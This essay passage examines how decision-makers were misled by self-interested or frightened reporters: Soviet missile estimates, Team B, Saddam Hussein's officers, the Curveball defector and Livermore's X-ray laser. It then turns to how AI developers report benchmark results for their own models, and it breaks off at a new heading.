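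Latham has a good answer to one rival explanation, that hawkish presidents appointed hawkish directors. He cites historians' view that party politics had relatively little to do with CIA appointments before 1977, and Helms served both Johnson and Nixon. The effect persists when Latham looks only at the years before 1977, and when he compares reports written under the same director. But analysts who had forecast too few missiles in the 1960s may have overcorrected in the 1970s, whoever was president, and seven presidencies are too few to separate overcorrection from pandering. The study makes pandering more believable, but it cannot show how much of the error pandering caused.

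### Team B

Critics of the CIA had good reason to complain about the underestimates of the 1960s. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders examine the same intelligence as its analysts and write rival assessments. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims under Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. One member, Daniel Graham, had defended MACV's ceiling as a colonel in Saigon, though Allen said Graham later admitted he had never believed it.

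Team B accused the agencies of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and was preparing to fight and win such a war. Its more specific claims proved inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976. By Latham's figures, the agencies were already overestimating Soviet launchers when the panel met, so its advice pushed them to overestimate further.

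The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found none, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Bomber Command's oil adviser had reasoned similarly in 1940, when he discounted photographs that showed little damage. A search cannot test the claim that a weapon exists if failing to find the weapon does not count against the claim.

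Team B's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to assess than its numbers. The panel was right that analysts can wrongly assume an opponent thinks as they do, but the organisers had picked its members for their known belief that the agencies underrated the Soviet threat. Such a panel would probably have reported a greater threat whether or not one existed, so its conclusion gave Bush little reason to change his mind. He could have learned more from the evidence it cited, or from any point on which its members found the threat smaller than they had expected.

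## Iraq before 2003: what Saddam Hussein and Washington were told

By late 2002 the Iraqi and American governments both had a false picture of Iraq's military power. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, believed that his army could hurt an invader badly enough to stop the invasion. The American government believed that he had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted his nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. Their search for banned weapons found no stockpiles.

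Historians know Saddam's side unusually well, because the invaders captured his government's files and many of its leaders. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), by the US military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis, draws on dozens of interviews and on almost 700 documents and recordings from a collection of nearly 600,000.

### Why officers told Saddam what he wanted to hear

In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down until peace came. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day the minister's wife received her husband's body in pieces. One of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's weapons industry, recalled that the other ministers then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay in power.

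Officers knew similar stories, including one about a brigadier who spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. A general who had heard these stories would praise a plan whether he thought it good or bad, so Saddam could learn nothing from his praise.

Saddam's anger at one critic could lead others to change their reports. At a military conference in December 1995, General Raad Hamdani argued that American aircraft could find and destroy any heavy force that Iraq built, and he proposed switching to light infantry and guerrilla war. Saddam replied angrily that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the hall would be dead. This ignored the men who had died in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hamdani, the other speakers had planned to say something similar but changed their reports. About two days later, the air force was due to report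 that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, but it reported instead that it would be stronger by then.

The people who controlled access to Saddam could also block truthful reports. In December 2002 some commanders of the Republican Guard, the regime's best-equipped troops, decided to tell him how weak their forces were. Just before the meeting, Saddam's personal secretary told them they had to make him happy, so they lied again.

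Saddam's younger son Qusay, who supervised the Guard, also blocked bad news. At the end of 2000, Saddam told him to deal with about 70 military vehicles that would not run. Qusay paid for repairs and sent a representative, who found the vehicles clean and freshly painted. In a second inspection, drivers tried to move them across the vehicle park, and none started. This was a good test, but Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles worked, so he ordered his staff not to correct the claim.

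At least five security organisations watched each senior commander. Hamdani, who by then commanded one of the Guard's two corps, made sure that all the spies, including those he was not supposed to know about, attended his staff meetings. Any spy he left out might have reported a secret meeting to Baghdad.

A decision-maker who receives reports from several rival sources can often learn from their disagreements. Saddam learned little this way because his services competed to find disloyalty, and none had much to gain by reporting that equipment did not work. Their surveillance also stopped officers from sharing information with each other. The commander of the Guard's other corps said he had to send out his own scouts to find neighboring friendly units.

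### Three warnings

A few officers did warn Saddam. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, had no part in the decision to invade Kuwait in August 1990. Soon afterwards he wrote two reports for Saddam, saying that war with America was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. On 18 September the high command met to discuss them. Khazraji began by describing the technological gap between the two sides and the exhaustion of Iraqi troops after eight years of war with Iran. Saddam grew angry and ended the meeting before Khazraji had finished.

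Saddam dismissed one Iraqi general before the American attack, which drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991. Another general recalled that no senior officer dared to suggest withdrawing before the American deadline of 15 January, because that would have implied that invading Kuwait was a mistake.

In October 1994 Saddam called the Republican Guard's senior officers to a meeting, where his son Qusay announced that Saddam had decided to invade Kuwait again. The Guard's commander immediately said his forces could easily conquer it. Some division commanders then gently warned that their troops were not yet able to fight the Americans. Saddam told them they were counting losses, while he saw a "spiritual battle". He reportedly considered imprisoning the most outspoken commander, but only warned him not to read so much.

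The officers had heard the decision before anyone asked for their views, so they knew which answer would please, like an analyst in Prendergast's model who knows what his boss thinks. Two Guard divisions moved towards Kuwait, tens of thousands of American soldiers arrived to defend it, and Iraq pulled back. Foreign governments concluded that their firmness had worked. But on a recording from late 1994, Saddam scoffed that four great powers had answered him with a memo. The division commanders had been right about the balance of forces, yet the episode left Saddam more contemptuous of the Americans.

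The third warning concerned the defence of Baghdad. On 18 December 2002 the Guard's chief of staff showed its commanders a new plan, using a wall map on which four coloured rings surrounded the city. When the Americans reached the first ring, all the units were to fall back together on Saddam's order. They would repeat this until they reached the innermost ring, and there fight to the death. The plan took no account of the rivers and canals around Baghdad. It also required close coordination between commanders who hardly dared to speak to one another, and Saddam would not let the army have maps of the city.

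Hamdani objected that nobody yet knew how the Americans would attack, and that massing troops around cities would not help against air power. Qusay answered that Saddam had already approved the plan and that the officers now had to make it work. The minister of defence, an experienced soldier whom other generals admired, stayed silent while more junior officers raised doubts. Planners met several more times before the war without agreeing how to carry out the plan.

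These accounts come largely from men whom they portray favorably. Khazraji described his own warning, and the accounts of 1994 and of the Baghdad plan rest mainly on Hamdani. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis describes Hamdani as the only one objecting to Qusay in one passage, but in another it describes several officers voicing concerns. The interviewers spent more than 20 hours with Hamdani and judged him truthful. They were warier of Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali for his gas attacks on the Kurds, who remembered details very well except when they concerned his own decisions.

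Some prisoners hoped for favours, and others were hiding their part in the regime's crimes. All of them could safely blame Saddam, who was still in hiding during the interviews and could not contradict them. The prewar recordings and papers are better evidence, because the people who made them were not trying to impress American interrogators.

### Good news on paper

In one of these recordings, from about 1993, the Guard's commander reviewed its performance in the 1991 war. He claimed that his forces had spread out so skilfully that America's nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles were useless against them. The United States had sent no Pershing missiles to that war, and spreading out had made the Iraqis easy targets for massed American tanks. *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* (Miles, 2006) says that Saddam had corrected his commanders' assessments and declared the war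 a victory because Iraq had stood up to 33 nations. Any officer asked for the lessons of the war then had to explain how Iraq had won it.

Saddam was also misled about new weapons. The Military Industrialization Commission, which was supposed to supply the armed forces despite international sanctions, listed more than 170 research projects for 2002–03. One senior official said that its leaders were too afraid of Saddam to refuse projects they knew to be impossible. When Saddam asked about progress, they showed him faked plans and designs.

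People exaggerated to Saddam out of greed as well as fear. He gave money and new cars to those who brought him promising ideas, and the commission's head said that this encouraged poorly paid professors to exaggerate their results. Like the Chinese officials who announced record harvests, they were rewarded long before their claims were tested, if they were tested at all. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's longest-serving ministers, called the commission's people liars and asked his interrogators why, if the commission had produced all these secret weapons, none of them worked. A former head of the navy said that the commission had promised him boats and missiles, but he still had neither when the war began three years later.

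Saddam's advisers claimed that the Al-Quds Army, a part-time militia, had seven million members. The real figure was probably close to 500,000, many of them barely committed. During the invasion, a military adviser inspected one area whose leaders had assured him that 30,000 militiamen were ready, and he found fewer than a tenth of them. The leaders told him that the rest were at home or changing shifts. The army command announced that the militia had driven back an American force and destroyed seven vehicles, in a battle that did not happen as described.

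As American troops approached Baghdad, Iraq's information minister announced victories, and foreign journalists laughed at him. He was largely repeating what the leadership heard from the front. On 30 March 2003, American tanks were a hundred miles south of Baghdad, refuelling for the final advance. That day, Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal.

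Fear does not explain all of Saddam's mistakes, nor does it explain Iraq's defeat. Accurate reports might have made the invasion harder, but the Americans were so strong that better planning would not have changed the outcome. Saddam also understood some of his weaknesses. About two months before the war, he decided that his air force would be worse than useless against American aircraft and ordered his commanders to hide the planes.

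Saddam's most serious mistake was to believe that the Americans would never march on Baghdad, a conclusion he seems to have reached himself. He reasoned that a country which had left Vietnam after 58,000 deaths, and Somalia after 19, would not accept the losses. In 1990 he told his advisers that he had forbidden his intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because such analysis was his speciality. His subordinates repeated his opinion back to him.

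### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

Saddam wanted the Americans to believe that he had given up his weapons of mass destruction, because the sanctions might then end, but he also wanted Iran and Israel to suspect that he still had some, so that they might hesitate to attack. Al-Majid recalled that Saddam told his senior colleagues Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because Israel might attack if he did.

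Many of Saddam's own officials were also unsure whether Iraq had hidden weapons. For months after the invasion, senior Iraqis told interviewers that such weapons might exist, though none claimed to know of any. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and might need them again against Iran, and the regime was so secretive that another unit could have had them without these officials' knowledge. At least one official also found the claim plausible because the CIA and Western governments were so sure of it. A CIA analyst who heard that official's opinion before the war might have taken it for confirmation from inside the regime, although it was based partly on the CIA's own certainty.

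In late 2002 Saddam decided to cooperate with the United Nations weapons inspectors. This was difficult because Iraq had no clear record of what it had destroyed. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions* event, Kevin Woods, who led the Iraqi Perspectives research, described a panic in 1995 after the former head of the weapons programmes defected. Officials destroyed documents, equipment and facilities without keeping a proper account. By 2002 they were unsure whether inspectors might still find contaminated soil or an old manual.

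Iraqi officers received orders to search their bases for chemical agents and to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. American intelligence intercepted a conversation about these orders between two Republican Guard commanders. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented it to the United Nations Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding nerve agents. The Iraqis were more likely trying to make sure that none were left.

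How much the intercept should have changed the analysts' beliefs depends on how likely a disarmed Iraq was to send such a message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Iraq with hidden nerve gas would send it with 60% probability. An analyst who sees no reason for a disarmed Iraq to send it might give that a 5% probability. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and a 50% belief that Iraq has hidden nerve gas rises to 92%. But if a disarmed Iraq preparing for inspectors would send the message with 50% probability, the ratio is 1.2, and the same belief rises to 55%.

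American analysts understandably chose the first reading because Iraq had deceived inspectors for a decade. For the same reason, they discounted Saddam's truthful denials, much as truthful reports of poor harvests were discounted in China in 1959.

### Curveball

In February 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by former senator Charles Robb and appeals court judge Laurence Silberman to investigate the intelligence failure. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

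The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, starts with the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which the intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities connected with them, and that it could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. In the late 1990s the agencies had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. They became more certain largely because of reports of mobile production units, which came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball.

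German intelligence officers questioned Curveball and shared what he said with the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon that collects intelligence from human sources. The information then reached the CIA and later Powell. The National Security Archive notes that both the commission and the Senate's intelligence committee traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. The commission concluded that he had made up his story.

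OnTheIssues (2005), a website that reprints the commission's findings, records that the Pentagon's service did not try to validate the source. Analysts discounted signs of trouble that appeared well before the October estimate, partly because they suggested unstable behaviour more than dishonesty. The commission judged the analysts "unduly wedded" to a source who supported what they already assumed.

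A simple calculation shows why checking Curveball himself mattered more than collecting more reports from him. Suppose an honest source reports mobile laboratories only if they exist, a fabricator reports them in any case, and there is a 20% chance that this source is a fabricator. A report is then certain if the laboratories exist and has a 20% probability if they don't:

likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.2 = 5

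An analyst who began 30% confident that the laboratories existed should become 68% confident after the first report. Further reports from the same man add nothing, because a fabricator would have supplied those too. If a background check cut the chance of fabrication to 2%, the ratio would rise from 5 to 50 and the analyst's confidence to 96%. A second, equally doubtful source who had learned of the laboratories independently would instead raise confidence from 68% to 91%, because the two ratios of 5 multiply to 25. But if the second source had heard the story from the first, the analyst should stay at 68%.

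Curveball's story influenced other judgments, which then looked like separate support for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that he influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. An analyst who believed his account of the mobile laboratories would naturally find other Iraqi weapons programmes more believable. A reader who then saw several alarming judgments could count them as several pieces of evidence, though they rested partly on the same man's story.

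Another apparent confirmation came from the intelligence agencies themselves. Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* cites a message of 20 December 2002 in which an assistant to the deputy director of central intelligence listed, as support for the mobile laboratories, that American contractors had replicated the design and that "it works". According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg investigated this and concluded that nobody had built such a mock-up or produced any biological agent. Only drawings seem to have existed. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one.

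### Political pressure or poor analysis

Power Line's *The media's curveball* (2005), a post on a conservative blog, quotes the commission's conclusion that the agencies' poor analytical tradecraft, "rather than political pressure", produced the wrong assessments. It also cites the finding that the CIA's post-war investigations found no evidence for another popular explanation, that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, had put Curveball forward to influence the Americans.

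The history of the Curveball reports supports the commission on this point. The reports began to reach Washington in 2000, before Bush took office, so his administration cannot have caused the initial failure to check the source. Analysts also had their own reasons to believe him, because Iraq had not fully accounted for its old stockpiles and some of its civilian plants could have made weapons.

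Five of the German officials responsible for Curveball, however, told Drogin and Goetz, writing for the Los Angeles Times, that they had warned the Americans about the limits of his information. They said he had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. In their view, the Bush administration and the CIA repeatedly exaggerated what he had said, and Bush misrepresented it when he warned of at least seven mobile factories making biological poisons. These officials also had a reason to shift blame, because Curveball, a fabricator, was their source.

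The two accounts largely concern different steps. Careless checking can explain how a false story got into the October estimate, while exaggeration by politicians can explain why the public heard so few doubts about it. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, so its rejection of political pressure as an explanation does not clear them of exaggerating that intelligence.

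A milder kind of pressure is also hard to rule out, in which analysts favour what they think the president believes, as some may have done when estimating Soviet missiles. This can happen without an order, so an inquiry that asks analysts whether anyone pressured them will probably miss it. Still, the evidence for poor analysis is more direct. The commission could point to a source whom the Pentagon's intelligence service never tried to validate and to warning signs that analysts had set aside, even though they did not risk prison or death for reporting their doubts.

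## The X-ray laser: a weapons laboratory reports to the White House

In the 1980s the White House had trouble judging a weapon that the government's own scientists were designing, as American analysts later did with weapons that another government might have been hiding before 2003.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". One proposed defence was an X-ray laser from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy. The laser's best-known advocate, the physicist Edward Teller, had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the laboratory.

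### A laser powered by a bomb

In a laser, an outside source of energy excites the atoms of a material. Light passing through the material then makes those atoms release more light of the same colour in the same direction. Most lasers use mirrors to send the light back and forth and strengthen the beam. Ordinary mirrors don't work for X-rays, so an X-ray laser has to build up its beam in one pass along a thin rod. It also needs an enormous amount of energy almost instantly.

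Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes how Livermore got that energy from a nuclear explosion. X-rays from the bomb would excite the rods, which would fire for a few billionths of a second before the blast destroyed them. In a version that leaked to a trade magazine in 1981, one bomb powered about 50 rods, each aimed at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

Livermore could test the device only by setting off a nuclear bomb under the Nevada desert. Equipment failed in the first attempt, in 1978, and the sensors failed in a test in March 1983. Tests in 1980 and on 16 December 1983 worked, giving the laboratory two useful results in five years. In a separate project to make X-ray lasers without bombs, the laboratory could fire several shots a day.

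Secrecy kept most outsiders from seeing even those results, and few people could have interpreted them. Keyworth, the president's science adviser, had the security clearance and a doctorate in physics, but he depended on measurements that Livermore made with its own instruments. Livermore also designed the tests, and a laboratory that chooses its own test can favour its case even if it reports the result honestly.

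### Ready for engineering

On 22 December 1983, six days after the successful test, Teller wrote to Keyworth. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), he reported that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the programme was ready for engineering.

Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the X-ray laser, drafted a correction on 28 December. He wanted to change the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", which implied a weaker understanding of the physics. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open, that nobody had established a military use for the laser, and that critical experiments had to come before any engineering.

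The first dispute was hard to settle because "qualitative" and "quantitative" agreement had no fixed meanings. GAO found no agreed figure, such as an 80% match, above which agreement counted as quantitative. If Teller had given Keyworth the predicted value, the measured value and the margin of error, Keyworth could have judged for himself how well they agreed.

Teller explained his remark about engineering by saying that he was a theoretical physicist. For him the basic question was whether an X-ray laser could work at all, and once a test had shown that it could, only engineering remained. An official deciding on a budget could easily take the same remark to mean that scientists knew the weapon would work. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't in 1988.

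Woodruff never sent his letter, because Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel said that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had attended briefings on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". In effect, Batzel relied on Keyworth to discount Teller's report. This is reasonable when the reader knows the writer well, but it fails once the writer addresses people who know less physics.

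### A module the size of a desk

A year later, on 28 December 1984, Teller wrote to two such people: Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser. By then Livermore had two designs. Super-Excalibur, which came out of theoretical calculations earlier in 1984, had a far higher target for brightness (the power the beam delivers within a given angle) than the original design, Excalibur.

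Teller told Nitze that a single Super-Excalibur module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force, if the missiles came into its field of view. Livermore had begun experiments on possible components but had not yet tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

Woodruff drafted another correction, dated 31 January 1985. He wrote that at current funding, Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness before the end of the century. With about $150 million a year for several years, it could do so sooner, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. He called a weapon close to the one Teller described "not impossible, but very unlikely."

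Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser itself, but objected to his asking Nitze for specific funding instead of going through the Department of Energy. He also pointed out that nothing in Teller's letters violated the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

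Woodruff did so on 7 February, when he spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail. But he left nothing in writing, so anyone who later opened Nitze's file would have found the claim without the correction. Woodruff didn't write to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object again. When he met two of McFarlane's staff later that month, they did not discuss the X-ray laser.

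Batzel was right about the qualifiers. Teller had written of "considerable luck", of what might be possible "in principle" and of what a module could "potentially" do. But such words let readers supply their own odds, so two people could accept every sentence of Teller's letters and still disagree widely about the weapon's chances. Suppose the weapon needs enough money, a correct theory and a way to turn the theory into hardware. With invented numbers, a sceptic who gives these chances of 50%, 30% and 30% would put the weapon's overall chance at 4.5%, while an enthusiast who gives each of them 90% would put it at 73%.

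Qualifiers are also the easiest part of a claim to drop when someone repeats it, and even a cautious writer can drop them. A few days before Woodruff wrote to the Department of Energy on 6 February 1985, he circulated an earlier version of the letter inside Livermore, in which he warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". In the version he sent to the department, he wrote instead that Super-Excalibur was conceptually simpler than the older design but that its physics might prove more difficult.

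### The adviser's warning

Teller was due to see Reagan on the afternoon of 11 June 1985. That day, in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, Keyworth (1985) warned Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, that Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé at Livermore, had made "some rather startling claims" for the X-ray laser. Teller would probably tell the president that a single device could destroy every Soviet missile, warhead and decoy. Keyworth called the device's feasibility uncertain. He had already briefed John Poindexter of the National Security Council staff in a November 1983 memo, *Your Upcoming Meeting with Edward Teller* (Keyworth, 1983).

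In his 1985 memo he also described the work as "quite unverifiable by either side", because it took place almost entirely in laboratories and underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union could not check each other's progress. The Department of Energy used this to argue for more money. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) records the department's view that Americans could assess a Soviet X-ray laser only by doing the same research themselves. By that reasoning, not knowing what the Soviets had achieved justified faster testing, whatever the American results were.

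Keyworth was well placed to act as a check. He understood the physics, knew Teller, and put his doubts on paper before the meeting. But his assessments also matched his preferences. He disliked the X-ray laser because it was nuclear and because either country could use it to strike first, and he wrote that the White House had deliberately kept it out of SDI's limelight. In the same memo he praised two other Livermore lasers, which he favoured, as breakthroughs that could permit a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988 or 1989.

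Despite his doubts, he thought the Department of Energy should find the $50 million to $80 million he expected Teller to request for underground experiments. A weapon with a small chance of working can still be worth testing. Believing the claim was riskier for Nitze, because he might have bargained with the Soviet Union as though the weapon were on its way.

Reagan met Teller and McFarlane for about a quarter of an hour. No minutes have turned up, so Keyworth's prediction doesn't prove what Teller said. In his diary that evening, the president wrote that Teller had reported on research into stopping nuclear missiles. The "bad news" was that Congress was "cutting our research funds at a critical moment". He didn't mention the X-ray laser or any doubt about it. A few lines earlier, writing about a lunch with space scientists, he had noted, also without qualification, that shuttle capacity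 would allow 300 people in orbit.

Reagan may have understood more than he wrote in his diary entry. McFarlane, who was in the room, had received a copy of Keyworth's memo, but there is no evidence that the president heard its warning. Even so, Teller did not get everything he wanted. Hecht writes that Reagan funded research but resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons in space, because he wanted to abolish all nuclear weapons. That objection did not depend on whether Teller's figures were right.

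### What the instruments recorded

Teller and Woodruff disagreed about how to describe the test results, but both relied on the same measurements, and some of those were wrong.

To find the beam's power, Livermore's scientists had to measure an intense pulse lasting billionths of a second, next to a nuclear explosion. One instrument recorded how brightly a set of reflectors shone when the laser struck them. George Maenchen, a Livermore physicist, warned that the explosion might heat the reflectors and make them glow by themselves. If three-quarters of the recorded light came from the reflectors' own glow, for example, the beam would have only a quarter of the power the scientists calculated.

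In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported a "design flaw" in the instruments. Members of Congress asked GAO to investigate, and the following year it concluded that there was no design flaw as such, but that past calculations of the beam's absolute power contained inaccuracies. The critics named in the newspaper questioned whether the beam was strong enough for a weapon, but none doubted that the device had produced a laser beam.

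The critics took part in the programme or peer-reviewed it, and most of them supported it. GAO therefore described them as offering constructive criticism, not as independent opponents. This makes their doubts more credible, since they did not want the work to end. It also means the programme had few outside critics who knew the details.

GAO could not explain in an unclassified report why it had ruled out a design flaw. It also judged that Livermore had not needed to delay its latest test, and gave its full answer in a classified briefing. Congress had asked GAO to check a claim that the public couldn't verify, but because GAO's full reasoning was classified, the public had to take its word for the conclusions.

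Officials in Washington heard the faulty measurements before the corrections. On 23 April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, on energy levels and efficiency that the tests had supposedly achieved. Livermore presented some of the same uncorrected results to the SDI office in June. It corrected the results that summer and held another briefing in July to revise what it had presented. Woodruff also objected to Wood's briefing, partly because the efficiency of a single beam showed little about a whole weapon. He gave his views to most of the other people who had received copies, but could not get a meeting with Casey.

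The errors may also affect the 1983 claim of "quantitative agreement", because a measurement that is too high can match a prediction that is also too high. But GAO's unclassified report does not name the three factors, so it is unclear whether the beam's power was one of them.

Livermore ran another test, called Goldstone, on 28 December 1985. According to Hecht, the beam was dimmer than the scientists had thought, and efforts to focus it also failed. Like the bomber crews of 1941, the scientists had believed their own reports until they had a better instrument. Even an honest official who passed on every qualifier in early 1985 would have given the White House some wrong numbers.

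### The official channel

Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes his grievance to the university, in which he explained that staying would have lent his credibility to Teller and Wood's statements. He accused the two men of giving policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information, and accused Batzel of refusing to let him correct it. The university's representative called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". When reporters asked Woodruff which claims he meant, he said they would never know, because the information was legitimately classified.

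After Woodruff's complaint became public, Congressman George Brown asked GAO to investigate. Its June 1988 report does not support the simple account in which two people exaggerated and a manager was honest. GAO compared the statements Woodruff challenged with those sent through what he called the official channel, which consisted of Livermore's managers and programme staff, including Woodruff himself.

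| Statement by Teller or Wood | What the official channel had told Washington |
|---|---|
| Three test results in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | Woodruff, January 1984: two in "excellent quantitative agreement", one in "solid qualitative agreement" |
| Excalibur's brightness within the foreseeable future | Similar dates in 1982, 1983 and 1984, on the assumption of budgets that never came |
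| Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years, with luck | The same brightness goal from early 1985, but no date |
| A specific number of independently aimed beams | A similar statement by Miller, earlier in the same month |
| One module against all Soviet land-based missiles | GAO did not search the records for this |

The first row is awkward for Woodruff because, less than three weeks after he drafted a letter objecting to Teller's phrase, he sent Keyworth and other officials a memo that used stronger words for two of the three results. But he also included the more important part of his objection, that the laboratory needed more data before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible.

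GAO also interviewed Livermore scientists who knew the programme, and they disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Most of those with an opinion thought reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible. That answer does little to distinguish Teller's position from Woodruff's, because Woodruff also thought the weapon "not impossible". GAO would have learned more by asking each scientist for a probability.

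The report's method limits what it can show. GAO used the official channel's statements as its standard of comparison without checking them, and did not try to decide whether either side was correct. If both channels were too optimistic, their statements would still have matched. GAO also relied on written documents as far as it could, but Batzel's decisions had led Woodruff to raise his objections in conversation. The comparison also does not cover the most extravagant claim, about the desk-sized module. Batzel told a congressional committee in February 1986 that no data supported that claim, though he later told GAO that no data refuted it either.

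Still, the finding deserves weight. Woodruff, Batzel, Teller and Wood all generally agreed with the information in the report. A separate inquiry for the Department of Energy found that Keyworth, Nitze, McFarlane and other recipients did not feel misled, and thought the presentations were no different from those of other experts with visionary ideas. Officials have reason to deny being fooled, and John Foster, who reported their answers, was a former director of Livermore. But the June 1985 memo supports Keyworth's answer.

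It seems most likely that optimism ran through the whole laboratory and that Teller and Wood took it further than their colleagues. Woodruff's strongest complaint was about the lack of a correction. Batzel let Teller, a famous founder of the laboratory, write to the White House about the laser, but discouraged Woodruff, the manager responsible for it, from replying in writing. George Dacey, the other investigator for the Department of Energy, thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but accepted that documenting Woodruff's views more fully would have left a more complete record.

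### After the report

Energy Secretary John Herrington responded to the dispute by warning weapons scientists not to disagree in public if it might damage the laboratory. "I put my money on Dr. Teller," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He wanted such arguments to stay inside the laboratory, but Woodruff had kept his there for almost two years before he stepped down. Woodruff said that the laboratory then reduced him to an entry-level analyst, and any colleague with similar doubts could see what had happened to him after he expressed them. The university eventually promised him a "suitable" job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*.

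Congressman Pete Stark called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO refused. GAO conceded that some of the scientists might have changed their opinions since, but said it had verified that its report accurately reflected what they said at the time. This reply answers a charge of misquotation, but it doesn't make the scientists' opinions a good test of whether Teller was right.

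In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society with access to classified results found that scientists still had to validate many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser before anyone could evaluate it for missile defence. Teller had declared the laser ready for engineering more than three years earlier. Goodwin reported in Physics Today that the conservative Heritage Foundation and others had attacked the study, and that the society's president had defended it, calling it as objective as humanly possible.

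Hecht suggests several reasons for Teller and Wood's optimism. As theorists, they may have misjudged the engineering. They may have wanted glory or been too attached to the idea to see its faults. They may also have hoped to frighten the Soviet Union. Hecht suspects that all of these played a part but cannot tell how much each mattered.

Underground tests of the laser continued until 1992. That July the Energy Department cancelled the last scheduled test under a new policy that allowed nuclear tests only to improve the safety and reliability of weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992). Two months earlier, Stars and Stripes (1992) wrote that the claim about the Soviet missile force in Teller's letter to Nitze had never come close to being substantiated.

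## What AI developers report about their own models

The officials who read about the X-ray laser depended on the laboratory's measurements of its own device. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position as the laboratory, because they build their models, run most of the early tests and choose which results to publish. But they report publicly, and their readers use the same figures to decide whether to buy a model, invest in its developer or restrict it.

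### System cards and benchmark scores

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model. The card describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and what safeguards the developer added. Much of the evidence is benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a score is usually the percentage the model gets right.

The score also depends on the test harness, the software, tools and settings around the model. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness gives it the task, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can see.

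Few readers can check the figures themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it. Until somebody else tests the model, a buyer has only the developer's numbers.

Small differences in scores still make news. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* reported that Google's model had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 59 to 58, on an index that combines nine benchmarks. Soon afterwards another Anthropic model took the lead with 65, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported the score and named three companies that use the model. The tests in the index also change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which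 describes how the index works, lists 14 older tests as "legacy" evaluations, so an investor who compares this year's score with last year's may be comparing results from different tests.

### A warning can also advertise

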